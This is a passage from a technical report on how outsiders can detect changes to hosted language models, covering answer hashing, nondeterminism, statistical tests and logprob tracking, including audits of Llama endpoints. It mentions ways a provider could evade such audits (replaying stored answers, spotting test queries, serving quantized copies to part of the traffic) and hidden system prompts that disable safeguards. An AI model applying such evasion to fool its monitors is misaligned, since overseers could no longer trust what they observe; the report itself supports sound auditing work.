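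OpenAI also changes the recommended replacements in its old notices. Its June 2026 notice about GPT-5 recommended `gpt-5.6-sol` in August and `gpt-6.1-sol` by November. Its entry on the March 2023 Codex shutdown now recommends GPT-4o, which didn't exist until 2024. OpenAI originally told Codex users to move to GPT-3.5. A historian relying on the current entry would misunderstand why researchers were so unhappy with the replacement.

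The same problem affects evidence of what a company promised. Anyone who wants to argue that OpenAI broke its six-month rule in October 2026 needs to know what the rule was at the time. Evaluators should save the model's description, the deprecation policy, the changelog and the relevant system card when they run a test, and again when they publish. They can also ask a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to save a copy, which is better evidence in a dispute because neither side controls the archive.

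### Independent archives and escrow

A shared archive of model answers would be the easiest improvement. Universities or government institutes could agree on a common set of prompts, run them on each new snapshot in its first week, and publish the results in one format. This would help researchers who want to study a model that is no longer available, and teams wouldn't each have to collect their own samples. The organizers would have to keep some prompts private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. They also couldn't publish answers that contained dangerous information.

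Researchers still couldn't use such an archive to answer new questions about an old model. That requires somebody to keep the weights and be able to run them. Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer of closed models could similarly deposit a model's weights, tokenizer, serving code and default system prompt on release day. After the model is retired, the custodian could run researchers' tests and give the researchers only the model's answers. No major developer seems to have made such a deposit.

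Security is the most serious objection. The weights of a leading model are very valuable, and a second copy gives thieves another target. The custodian could keep the copy offline and connect it only for scheduled tests, but the copy would still need protection comparable to the developer's. Competitors might also pose as researchers and use the model's answers to train their own models, so the custodian would have to limit how many questions each team could ask. The deposit would also need regular maintenance, or the old serving code might not run on the chips available ten years later.

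Escrow also would not show whether the developer had deposited the model it served. The custodian could check this by comparing the deposited model's answers with samples from the live endpoint while both were available. Once the endpoint is gone, the custodian would have only archived samples to compare against.

A simpler arrangement would be for the developer to keep the weights and run outsiders' tests on retired models at announced times. This would cost little and avoid the risk of storing a second copy elsewhere, but researchers would have to trust the developer to load the right model. It seems the most realistic next step for Anthropic, which already preserves its weights and handles requests for Opus 3. Escrow would make more sense for the few models that regulators or courts may need to examine years later, when the developer may have a strong interest in the result or no longer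 exist.

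## Can an outsider compare hashes of the model's answers?

The simplest way to check a closed model is to send it a fixed set of prompts at temperature zero, hash the answers, then repeat this a month later and compare the hashes. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so an unchanged model should return the same text and therefore the same hashes. The check costs almost nothing, requires no statistics, and the tester needs to store only 64 characters per answer.

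Checking whether the answers are identical frequently raises false alarms, because hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Hashing makes this worse, because a missing comma changes the hash as completely as a new answer does.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Because computers round as they add, the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits:

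- (1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time
- 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for each token, and small differences get through.

A chip that always adds numbers in the same order always gets the same total, so rounding alone doesn't explain why answers vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the design of graphics chips (GPUs) is not the main cause either. Many engineers had blamed it because GPUs run thousands of calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. In a test included in the article, a GPU repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

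The order of the additions mostly depends on how busy the server is. Providers save money by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and combine their partial totals, which changes the order. A customer can't see or control how many other people are using the server. This also happens on other kinds of chips.

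*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes. Requests may reach different types of GPU or versions of the software. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts," in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Each part has limited capacity, so other customers' requests can affect which weights process a token.

These differences usually change the chosen token only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, such as 40.01% and 40.00%. The model then continues from a different token, so the rest of the answer can also differ.

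A long answer has more chances to go wrong. As an illustration, suppose that noise flips one token in a thousand and that each flip is independent. A 1,000-token answer then repeats exactly with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%:

| Length of answer | Chance of an exact repeat |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 99% |
| 100 tokens | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.7% |

Using more prompts increases the risk of a false alarm. With 20 prompts and 100-token answers, all the hashes from an unchanged model would match only 14% of the time. Reasoning increases the risk further, because a model may produce thousands of tokens before its answer, and a flip in any of them can affect what follows. The real rate of flips depends on the model, the prompt and the server, and flips happen mostly where two tokens are almost equally likely.

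### The same question 1,000 times

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so even a tester who had saved that answer would have had only a 7.8% chance of seeing it again.

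All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." Both are correct. Hashing only the first 100 tokens would have caused no false alarms on this prompt, but nobody could have known in advance where the answers would split.

The lab then replaced parts of the serving software with batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests it handles together. Ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 one time and leave it whole the next. The new code always used pieces of a fixed size, such as 256, with the remaining 232 numbers in a last piece. With this code, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical.

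This made the model slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, or 62% longer than the ordinary software. Later that month, developers added a deterministic mode to SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% slowdown. vLLM, the open-source program that Thinking Machines Lab had modified, has since gained its own batch-invariant mode.

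These modes help people who run open-weight models themselves. A customer of a closed model can't install them, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists no setting that turns one on. A 34% slowdown across a whole service would be very expensive, but a provider could offer auditors a deterministic endpoint at a higher price. The provider would also have to keep the hardware and software fixed, because batch-invariant code guarantees identical results only if those stay the same, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. A new hash would then be good evidence of a change, but the change could be to a chip and not the weights. Auditors would also need evidence that ordinary customers were getting the same model.

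### OpenAI's seed and system fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI added two fields to its API to make answers more repeatable. The customer could send a `seed` to make the random choices repeatable, and the response included a `system_fingerprint`, a code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. OpenAI expected its updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year. If the answers and the fingerprint both changed, the customer would know that an update might be responsible.

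A demonstration in OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows how limited this was. It prompts GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with the seed fixed at 123 and the temperature at zero. All five responses have the same fingerprint, but they contain four different texts, each only 72 to 113 tokens long.

The texts are much more alike than in an earlier run without a seed, and OpenAI credits the seed. But the earlier run used a temperature of 0.7 and this one used zero, so two settings changed at once. At temperature zero there are no random choices for a seed to control, so the lower temperature probably made the texts more alike.

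Microsoft warned Azure customers in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* that answers could vary even with the same seed and fingerprint, and that longer answers were generally less repeatable. The fingerprint could also change when the model apparently hadn't. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer made four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and got one fingerprint three times and another once, probably because different servers had slightly different setups. A tester could still have recorded every fingerprint that appeared in a normal week and watched for a new one.

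OpenAI now marks both fields as deprecated and names no replacement. A user in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found no seed setting in the Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new projects. OpenAI set shutdown dates of September 28 and October 23, 2026, for the two models that first supported the fields. Fingerprints are still worth saving when they are available, but researchers can't base a long-term check on them. Cohere, another developer, still offers a seed but warns that updates behind the scenes may stop it from giving the same results.

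### Claude without a temperature setting

The basic hash check no longer works on Anthropic's newest models, because customers can't set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the October 2026 version removed `temperature`, along with `top_k` (which limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens) and `top_p` (which limits it to the most likely tokens up to a combined probability). If only `temperature` had been removed, customers could still have made the software pick the most likely token by setting `top_k` to 1.

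A customer who keeps using an earlier API version can still use these settings on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Even on that version, Anthropic rejects non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, and doesn't promise to keep any of the other three beyond February 17.

At the default setting, answers vary by design. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey," with a random number deciding which. If one word has a probability of 73% and the other 27%, two requests return the same word 61% of the time. With ten such choices, two answers would be identical less than 1% of the time, even on a stable server.

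The change can also break a monitoring script that has worked for years. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that new versions of its programming libraries, such as version 2.0.0 for Python, use the new API version by default. A tester who updates the library without changing the script will start getting errors, which at least make the problem obvious. When an OpenAI reasoning model rejects a temperature or seed, Pramana, a tool that sends test prompts to several companies' models, retries without the setting and logs a warning. A tester who missed the warning could mistake the extra randomness for a new model.

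### Why a matching hash can mislead

Anthropic suggests guiding the model with prompts instead of the removed settings. A tester could ask for one-word answers, which are much more likely to repeat. But nearly every model will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, so a matching hash is little help in identifying which one is running.

Even a large update leaves many short answers the same. Between March and June 2023, only 12.2% of GPT-4's answers on a medical licensing exam changed. Five questions chosen at random from that exam would have shown no difference about 52% of the time. More prompts would help, but they have to cover the behavior that changed, since geography questions would not reveal a stricter biology classifier.

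Temperature zero also hides changes in the model's probabilities. If the most likely token's probability falls from 95% to 55%, the software still picks it and the hash stays the same, but a user at an ordinary temperature will see other answers much more often. Logprobs would show the difference. They also vary between identical requests, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) average them in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

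A match may also come from a stored answer. An intermediary can save a response and return it to the next person who sends the same prompt, and some testing software reuses saved responses to avoid paying twice. The tester may then be comparing an old answer with itself. Ordinary prompt caching is different, because the provider saves its processing of the start of a prompt but the model still writes a new answer. OpenAI reports how many prompt tokens were reused in a field called `cached_tokens`.

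A dishonest provider could store answers on purpose and replay them after changing the model. The hash check makes this easy, because the tester has to send exactly the same prompt each time and the provider sees it the first time. Keeping the prompts out of public benchmarks doesn't prevent this. Using new prompts would, but the tester would have no earlier answers to compare against.

If the answer wasn't stored, a match on a long text is strong evidence that the model hasn't changed much, because a substantially different model is very unlikely to write the same 1,000 tokens about Feynman. A mismatch is weak evidence of a change, since the Qwen model's own answers usually didn't match each other. If 30 long answers all matched on a busy commercial service, stored answers would be a more likely explanation than luck.

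### What answer hashes are good for

A hash works much better as proof that nobody has edited a saved transcript. An evaluator can put all the requests, settings and responses into one file, hash it on the day of the test, and publish the hash somewhere that reliably records the date. If a developer later disputes the results, the evaluator can release the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches the published one. Variation between runs doesn't affect this check because the model doesn't have to reproduce its answers.

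The evaluator can also keep the prompts secret until then, because nobody can work backward from the hash to a long file. Short files are riskier. If the file contains only "yes" or "no," an outsider can hash both words and see which matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this, as long as the evaluator keeps the string.

Every OpenAI response contains its own ID and the time of the request, so two complete responses never have the same hash, even if the answers are identical. A tester who wants to compare answers should therefore hash only the text, though hashing the entire response is better for preserving a transcript. Hashing each month's requests also helps, because a change in that hash shows that the tester's own prompts or settings have changed.

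The published hash proves that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the model wrote the answers. A dishonest evaluator could have invented them, or run the test ten times and kept only the worst result. Publishing the number of planned runs in advance makes it harder to leave some out. A provider could rule out invented answers by signing each response together with the model ID, which would prove that the provider sent that text under that name.

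Anthropic attaches signed credentials to some image files that Claude produces. Text gets a watermark, a pattern in word choice that someone with the right key can detect. The watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not which version, and it can remain detectable after light editing, so it can't replace a hash of the transcript.

Saved answers can also become more useful if a developer later publishes a retired model's weights or lets a neutral custodian hold them. Somebody can then run the saved text through the model and compare each token with the one the model would have chosen at that point. A mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, because the verifier always continues from the saved text. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider and the verifier used the same seed. An evaluator who may want to run this check should therefore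 save the seed too, if there was one.

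## Can samples of text show that a model has changed?

A single mismatched answer is weak evidence that a model has changed. An auditor learns more by collecting many answers on each of two dates and checking whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

The test's null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same probability distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Auditors usually raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, so about 5% of tests on an unchanged model give a false alarm. A test can also miss a real change. Its power is the probability of detecting one, which depends on how big the change is and how many answers the auditor collects. A test with 30% power would pass a changed model 70% of the time, so a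 pass means little unless the auditor knows the test's power.

### Rerunning a benchmark

The most familiar check is to run the same benchmark twice. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right in March (80%) and 380 in June (76%). The standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) for a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is 1.8 percentage points for March and 1.9 for June. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points, using the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The four-point drop is only about 1.5 times that standard error (*z* = 1.5), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 13% of the time.

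But both runs used the same questions, so they are not independent. Some questions are easy for the model in both months and others are hard in both, and the calculation above counts that variation as noise. Miller recommends comparing the results question by question. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard choice for such data, uses only the questions where the two results differ. If nothing has changed, each of these is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If *b* questions go one way and *c* go the other, *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

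| Right in March, wrong in June | Wrong in March, right in June | *z* | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 90 | 70 | 1.6 | 11% |

The score falls from 80% to 76% in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence of a change. An auditor who kept only the two scores, not the individual results, couldn't tell which row applied.

Asking each question several times helps further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from which questions the benchmark happens to include. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold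 to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. An auditor looking for a change is in an even better position, because a real change on these 164 problems counts whatever the model would do on others.

Unless the tester wants to study the model at a low temperature, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can bias the score.

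Even a precise benchmark score can miss a change, though, because it reflects only whether each answer is right, not how the model worded it. Cai and colleagues compared open-weight models with copies quantized to 8 bits per weight. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%.

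### Comparing the wording of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test that uses the wording itself. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), they compare a sample from an endpoint with a reference sample, which can come from published weights or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples

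If both samples come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the samples as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero. The result depends on how the auditor measures similarity. Gao and colleagues got their best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

As a small example, suppose an endpoint gives four answers to a question about the weather in March and four in June:

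- March: "It is cold," "It is wet," "It is grey," "It is mild"
- June: "It feels cold," "It feels wet," "It feels grey," "It feels mild"

Any two March answers match in two positions, and so do any two June answers. Of the 16 pairs of a March answer and a June answer, four match in two positions and 12 match in one, for an average of 1.25. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25, or 1.5.

A permutation test shows whether 1.5 is unusually high. The auditor divides the eight answers into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and calculates the MMD each time. The true division gives 1.5, and no other gives more than 0.33. If the dates made no difference, the true division would have the highest MMD only one time in 35, so the p-value is about 3%. Real samples have too many possible divisions to try them all, so the auditor shuffles the answers at random, perhaps 1,000 times. With several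 prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models, comparing each one at full precision with quantized and watermarked versions. The models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With ten continuations per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Looking for exact repeats worked less well than counting matching positions, because a small sample may not contain any repeats.

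The test can also detect changes unrelated to its prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code for a single pass through the training data, the test still detected the difference more than half the time using Wikipedia prompts. That is encouraging for an auditor who can't guess what a developer will change. But full fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout a model, and the test could miss a narrower change.

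### An audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest, and counted a difference only if an endpoint's answers didn't match either. Eleven endpoints failed:

| Company | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
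| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale | 0 of 13 |

Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the test can't identify the cause. In one published example, Perplexity's continuations of a book reference kept repeating the same publisher and year, while those from Meta's weights varied. Either a smaller model or the right model at a lower temperature could produce that repetition. A pass also doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. All of Together's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization.

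### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

Model Equality Testing involves sending the same prompt many times, which is unlike ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and takes the prompts from real conversations, but the auditor must have a trusted copy of the model.

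The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times. It also scores all 101 answers, including the endpoint's. At every position in an answer, the copy ranks all the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains. An answer made up of likely tokens gets a low score. The auditor then works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 others:

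*r* = (number of reference answers with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score)/100

Here *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 reference answers score lower and four score the same, *r* falls between 0.30 and 0.34.

When the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens the genuine model finds unlikely will produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the unevenness. It sorts the *n* values and calculates

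ω² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum of ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th smallest value. For four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the MMD test, allowing each 100 requests. They varied the substitute's share of the answers from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, the rank test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21%. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral, averaging between 4% and 9%, about what false alarms alone would produce. The rank test detected hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards much more easily, averaging between 86% and 90%.

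The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. On a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's alarm rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

Anyone with a trusted copy of the model may get even better results by checking individual tokens, if the provider also shares the random seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But outsiders can't use either method on a closed model.

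### Counting words

*You've Changed* (2025), by Dima, Foulds and colleagues, presents a method that uses only a model's text output. The researchers have the model write thousands of short pieces, such as fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measure simple features of each one, including its length, how positive it sounds and how varied its vocabulary is.

They compare the values from two dates with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of the March reviews have fewer than 100 words, but 55% of the June reviews do, a gap of 0.15. With 1,000 reviews from each month, any gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so this would be clear evidence of a change. With 100 reviews from each, the cutoff is about 0.19, so the same gap would not be significant.

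Measuring more features makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor ran 11 independent tests at the 5% level on an unchanged model, at least one would raise a false alarm 43% of the time. Dima and colleagues correct for this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests, so with 11 tests it drops from 5% to about 0.45%.

To find out how small a change they could detect, researchers mixed texts from two OpenAI models, `text-davinci-003` and its successor `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, in different proportions. Word count worked best. With 11,000 texts in each collection, it distinguished 97% of pairs of collections whose shares of the newer model's text differed by three percentage points. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of pairs that differed by two points. It never detected a difference of one point.

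These results probably overstate how sensitive the method usually is. The newer model's texts averaged about 280 tokens against 110, so counting words easily told the two models apart. Detecting an update that didn't change the length would require another feature, and several of those tested couldn't detect even a difference of ten points. The samples are also large, and 11,000 texts of the newer model's average length would cost about $30 at OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol. That makes a monthly test affordable, but not an hourly one.

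The method can also detect that a hidden instruction has been added. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt, and 3,000 more after adding a line that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and told it to ignore that description. The individual reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Calling the model the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test correctly detected a change, but an auditor who tried to infer this second instruction from the drop in sentiment would have guessed wrong.

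### Testing again every month

An auditor who tests an endpoint every month for a year at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model never changes. A stricter cutoff for each test fixes this, but the auditor has to decide in advance how many tests to run and will miss more real changes.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve the problem with a form of betting. The auditor picks a behavior, such as toxicity, and uses a program to score each answer from 0 to 1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, on each new pair of answers, that the earlier and current versions will score differently. A small neural network chooses the bets by looking for differences in the previous answers. If it assigns values φ(*b*) to the earlier version's score and φ(*b*′) to the current one's, the auditor's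 money is multiplied by

1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)

If the values are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the money grows by 20%. When the versions behave identically, no betting strategy can expect to make money, and the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every batch, raise an alarm if the total reaches $20, and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5% over the whole period. Seventeen gains of 20% in a row would trigger the alarm.

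The auditor can also choose to tolerate small changes, because with enough answers an exact test will eventually detect differences too small to matter. To do this, the auditor divides every multiplier by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance, so that slight differences no longer add up to an alarm. When ε is 0.05, a gain of 20% becomes a gain of about 14%.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama3-8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and it needed fewer answers for more heavily altered versions. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But the test covers only the behavior the auditor chooses, so a toxicity test could miss a model that had become worse at mathematics.

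Each bet should use new answers from both versions, because reusing old ones undermines the guarantee. The earlier version of a closed model may be unavailable by the time the auditor needs it, so an auditor who plans to compare 100 answers a month for two years should save 2,400 answers from that version at the start. For more frequent checks, Chauvin and colleagues consider Model Equality Testing too expensive and propose comparing single tokens instead.

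### What can a closed model's earlier answers show?

The tests differ in whether they need the model's weights:

| Test | What it compares | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rerun | Which questions the model gets right | Yes |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording, position by position | Yes, with earlier answers as the reference |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The endpoint's answer with 100 from a trusted copy | No |
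| *API-TAIL* | How surprising each answer is to a trusted copy | No |
| *You've Changed* | Features such as length and sentiment | Yes |
| Richter and colleagues' betting test | Scores for one chosen behavior | Yes, with enough saved answers |

For a closed model, a test can show a change since the first sample, but not whether that sample came from the model the developer described. Suppose a company publishes safety results for a full-precision model but serves a quantized copy from the first day. An auditor who collects reference answers that day will sample the copy, and later tests will pass as long as the company keeps serving it. If the company then switches to the full-precision model, the test may report a change even though the endpoint now matches its description.

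A new system prompt or default setting can change the answers as much as new weights can, so an alarm doesn't show that the weights have changed. These tests also assume that each answer is an independent draw, which isn't true if a router keeps sending a tester to the same server, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Spreading the requests over several days and accounts helps. If a test raises an alarm when comparing two reference samples taken a week apart, before any known change, it is detecting ordinary variation, and the auditor needs a higher threshold.

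### Small changes, mixed traffic and honest differences

Quantization is the hardest common change to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier reached about 98% when the answers came from entirely different models.

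They also tried Model Equality Testing on 8-bit copies. For smaller models, its power to detect them was below 20% and usually close to the 5% false alarm rate. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, who reported good power against 8-bit copies with similar prompts, answer lengths and temperature. Zhu and colleagues' low figures for Gemma and Mistral support the more pessimistic result. Until someone explains the difference, a pass on a few hundred answers shouldn't count as evidence that a model hasn't been quantized to 8 bits.

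Changes are even harder to detect when a provider sends only some requests to the altered model. For larger Llama models, the test could detect the 8-bit copy when that copy answered every request. When the copy answered only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, so a provider that secretly quantized a fifth of its traffic would be no more likely to fail than an honest one.

Honest providers can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They warn that software differences can cause false alarms in the MMD test too, and cite Together as a reputable provider whose answers were far from the reference. However, every Together endpoint passed Gao and colleagues' audit, which weakens that example.

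*API-TAIL* has better evidence of the problem. When the researchers left penalties for repeated words out of their list of legitimate settings, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits that used short answers. Adding the penalties to the list lowered the rate to 3.5%.

Tests that tolerate legitimate differences in settings are less able to detect a substituted model. *API-TAIL* set the alarm thresholds of all the tests high enough to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings, then had a cheaper model answer 10% of 200 requests. On short answers, the MMD and rank tests caught essentially none of these substitutions, while its own test caught 33% for Qwen and 89% for Gemma. That test finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still far more surprising than the genuine model's usually are. For Gemma, more than eight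 such answers out of 200 set off an alarm. *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of the competing tests, so their developers might have got better results, but they would need a large improvement to catch up.

Comparing a closed endpoint with its own past avoids part of this problem, because the auditor doesn't need to know which settings other hosts use. The auditor can also collect more answers, which makes small changes and mixed traffic easier to detect. If the provider can recognize test queries and answer them differently, more answers would not help, but secure hardware might.

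## Can an endpoint be monitored cheaply from single tokens?

Comparing whole answers requires hundreds or thousands of them, which makes hourly checks on many endpoints too expensive for most outsiders. A group of French researchers has developed two methods that request only one token at a time. They work because most changes to a model alter weights throughout it, and those weights help determine the first token of every answer, even to a meaningless prompt. The test prompt doesn't have to relate to what the developer changed.

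### Tracking the logprobs of one token

In the first method, logprob tracking, an auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the logprobs returned with it. Endpoints that offer logprobs give them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a single request yields several precise numbers instead of one word. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, each token's logprob varied around a steady average, so their test compares averages.

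The auditor collects the same number of responses on two dates. If *a*ᵢ is the average logprob of token *i* on the first date and *b*ᵢ its average on the second, the test statistic for *n* tokens is the average size of the difference:

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|)/*n*

A token near the bottom of the list may be missing from some responses. When it is, the researchers fill in the lowest logprob from that response, because the missing value can't be higher.

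Suppose an endpoint gives these averages over ten responses in March and ten in June:

| First token | March | June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50 (61%) | −0.62 (54%) | 0.12 |
| "The" | −1.60 (20%) | −1.45 (23%) | 0.15 |
| "This" | −2.30 (10%) | −2.33 (10%) | 0.03 |

Here *S* is 0.30/3, or 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor runs a permutation test, which 1,000 times shuffles the 20 responses into two groups of ten and calculates *S*. If only four shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.4%.

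This change would be hard to detect from the text alone. At temperature zero, the endpoint would begin its answer with "It" in both months. At temperature 1, the share of answers beginning with "It" would fall from 61% to 54%, and an auditor would need about 800 answers from each month for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### How small a change can it detect?

To compare tests on small changes, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The researchers used five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, and gave each test ten answers per prompt from the original and ten from the copy.

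The tests were scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher value when the model has changed than when it hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Test | ROC AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour at roughly GPT-4.1's price. An auditor spending $0.14 a year therefore needs ten hours to collect ten new responses. The margins of error for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage over a small benchmark is its lower price. Model Equality Testing did much worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, probably because many of these changes are far smaller than quantization.

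Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with just one weight in 1,024 removed. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions required removing one weight in 16, and Model Equality Testing required removing half. A longer prompt raised the AUC by only about 0.01. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the same sensitivity on a frontier model is plausible but untested.

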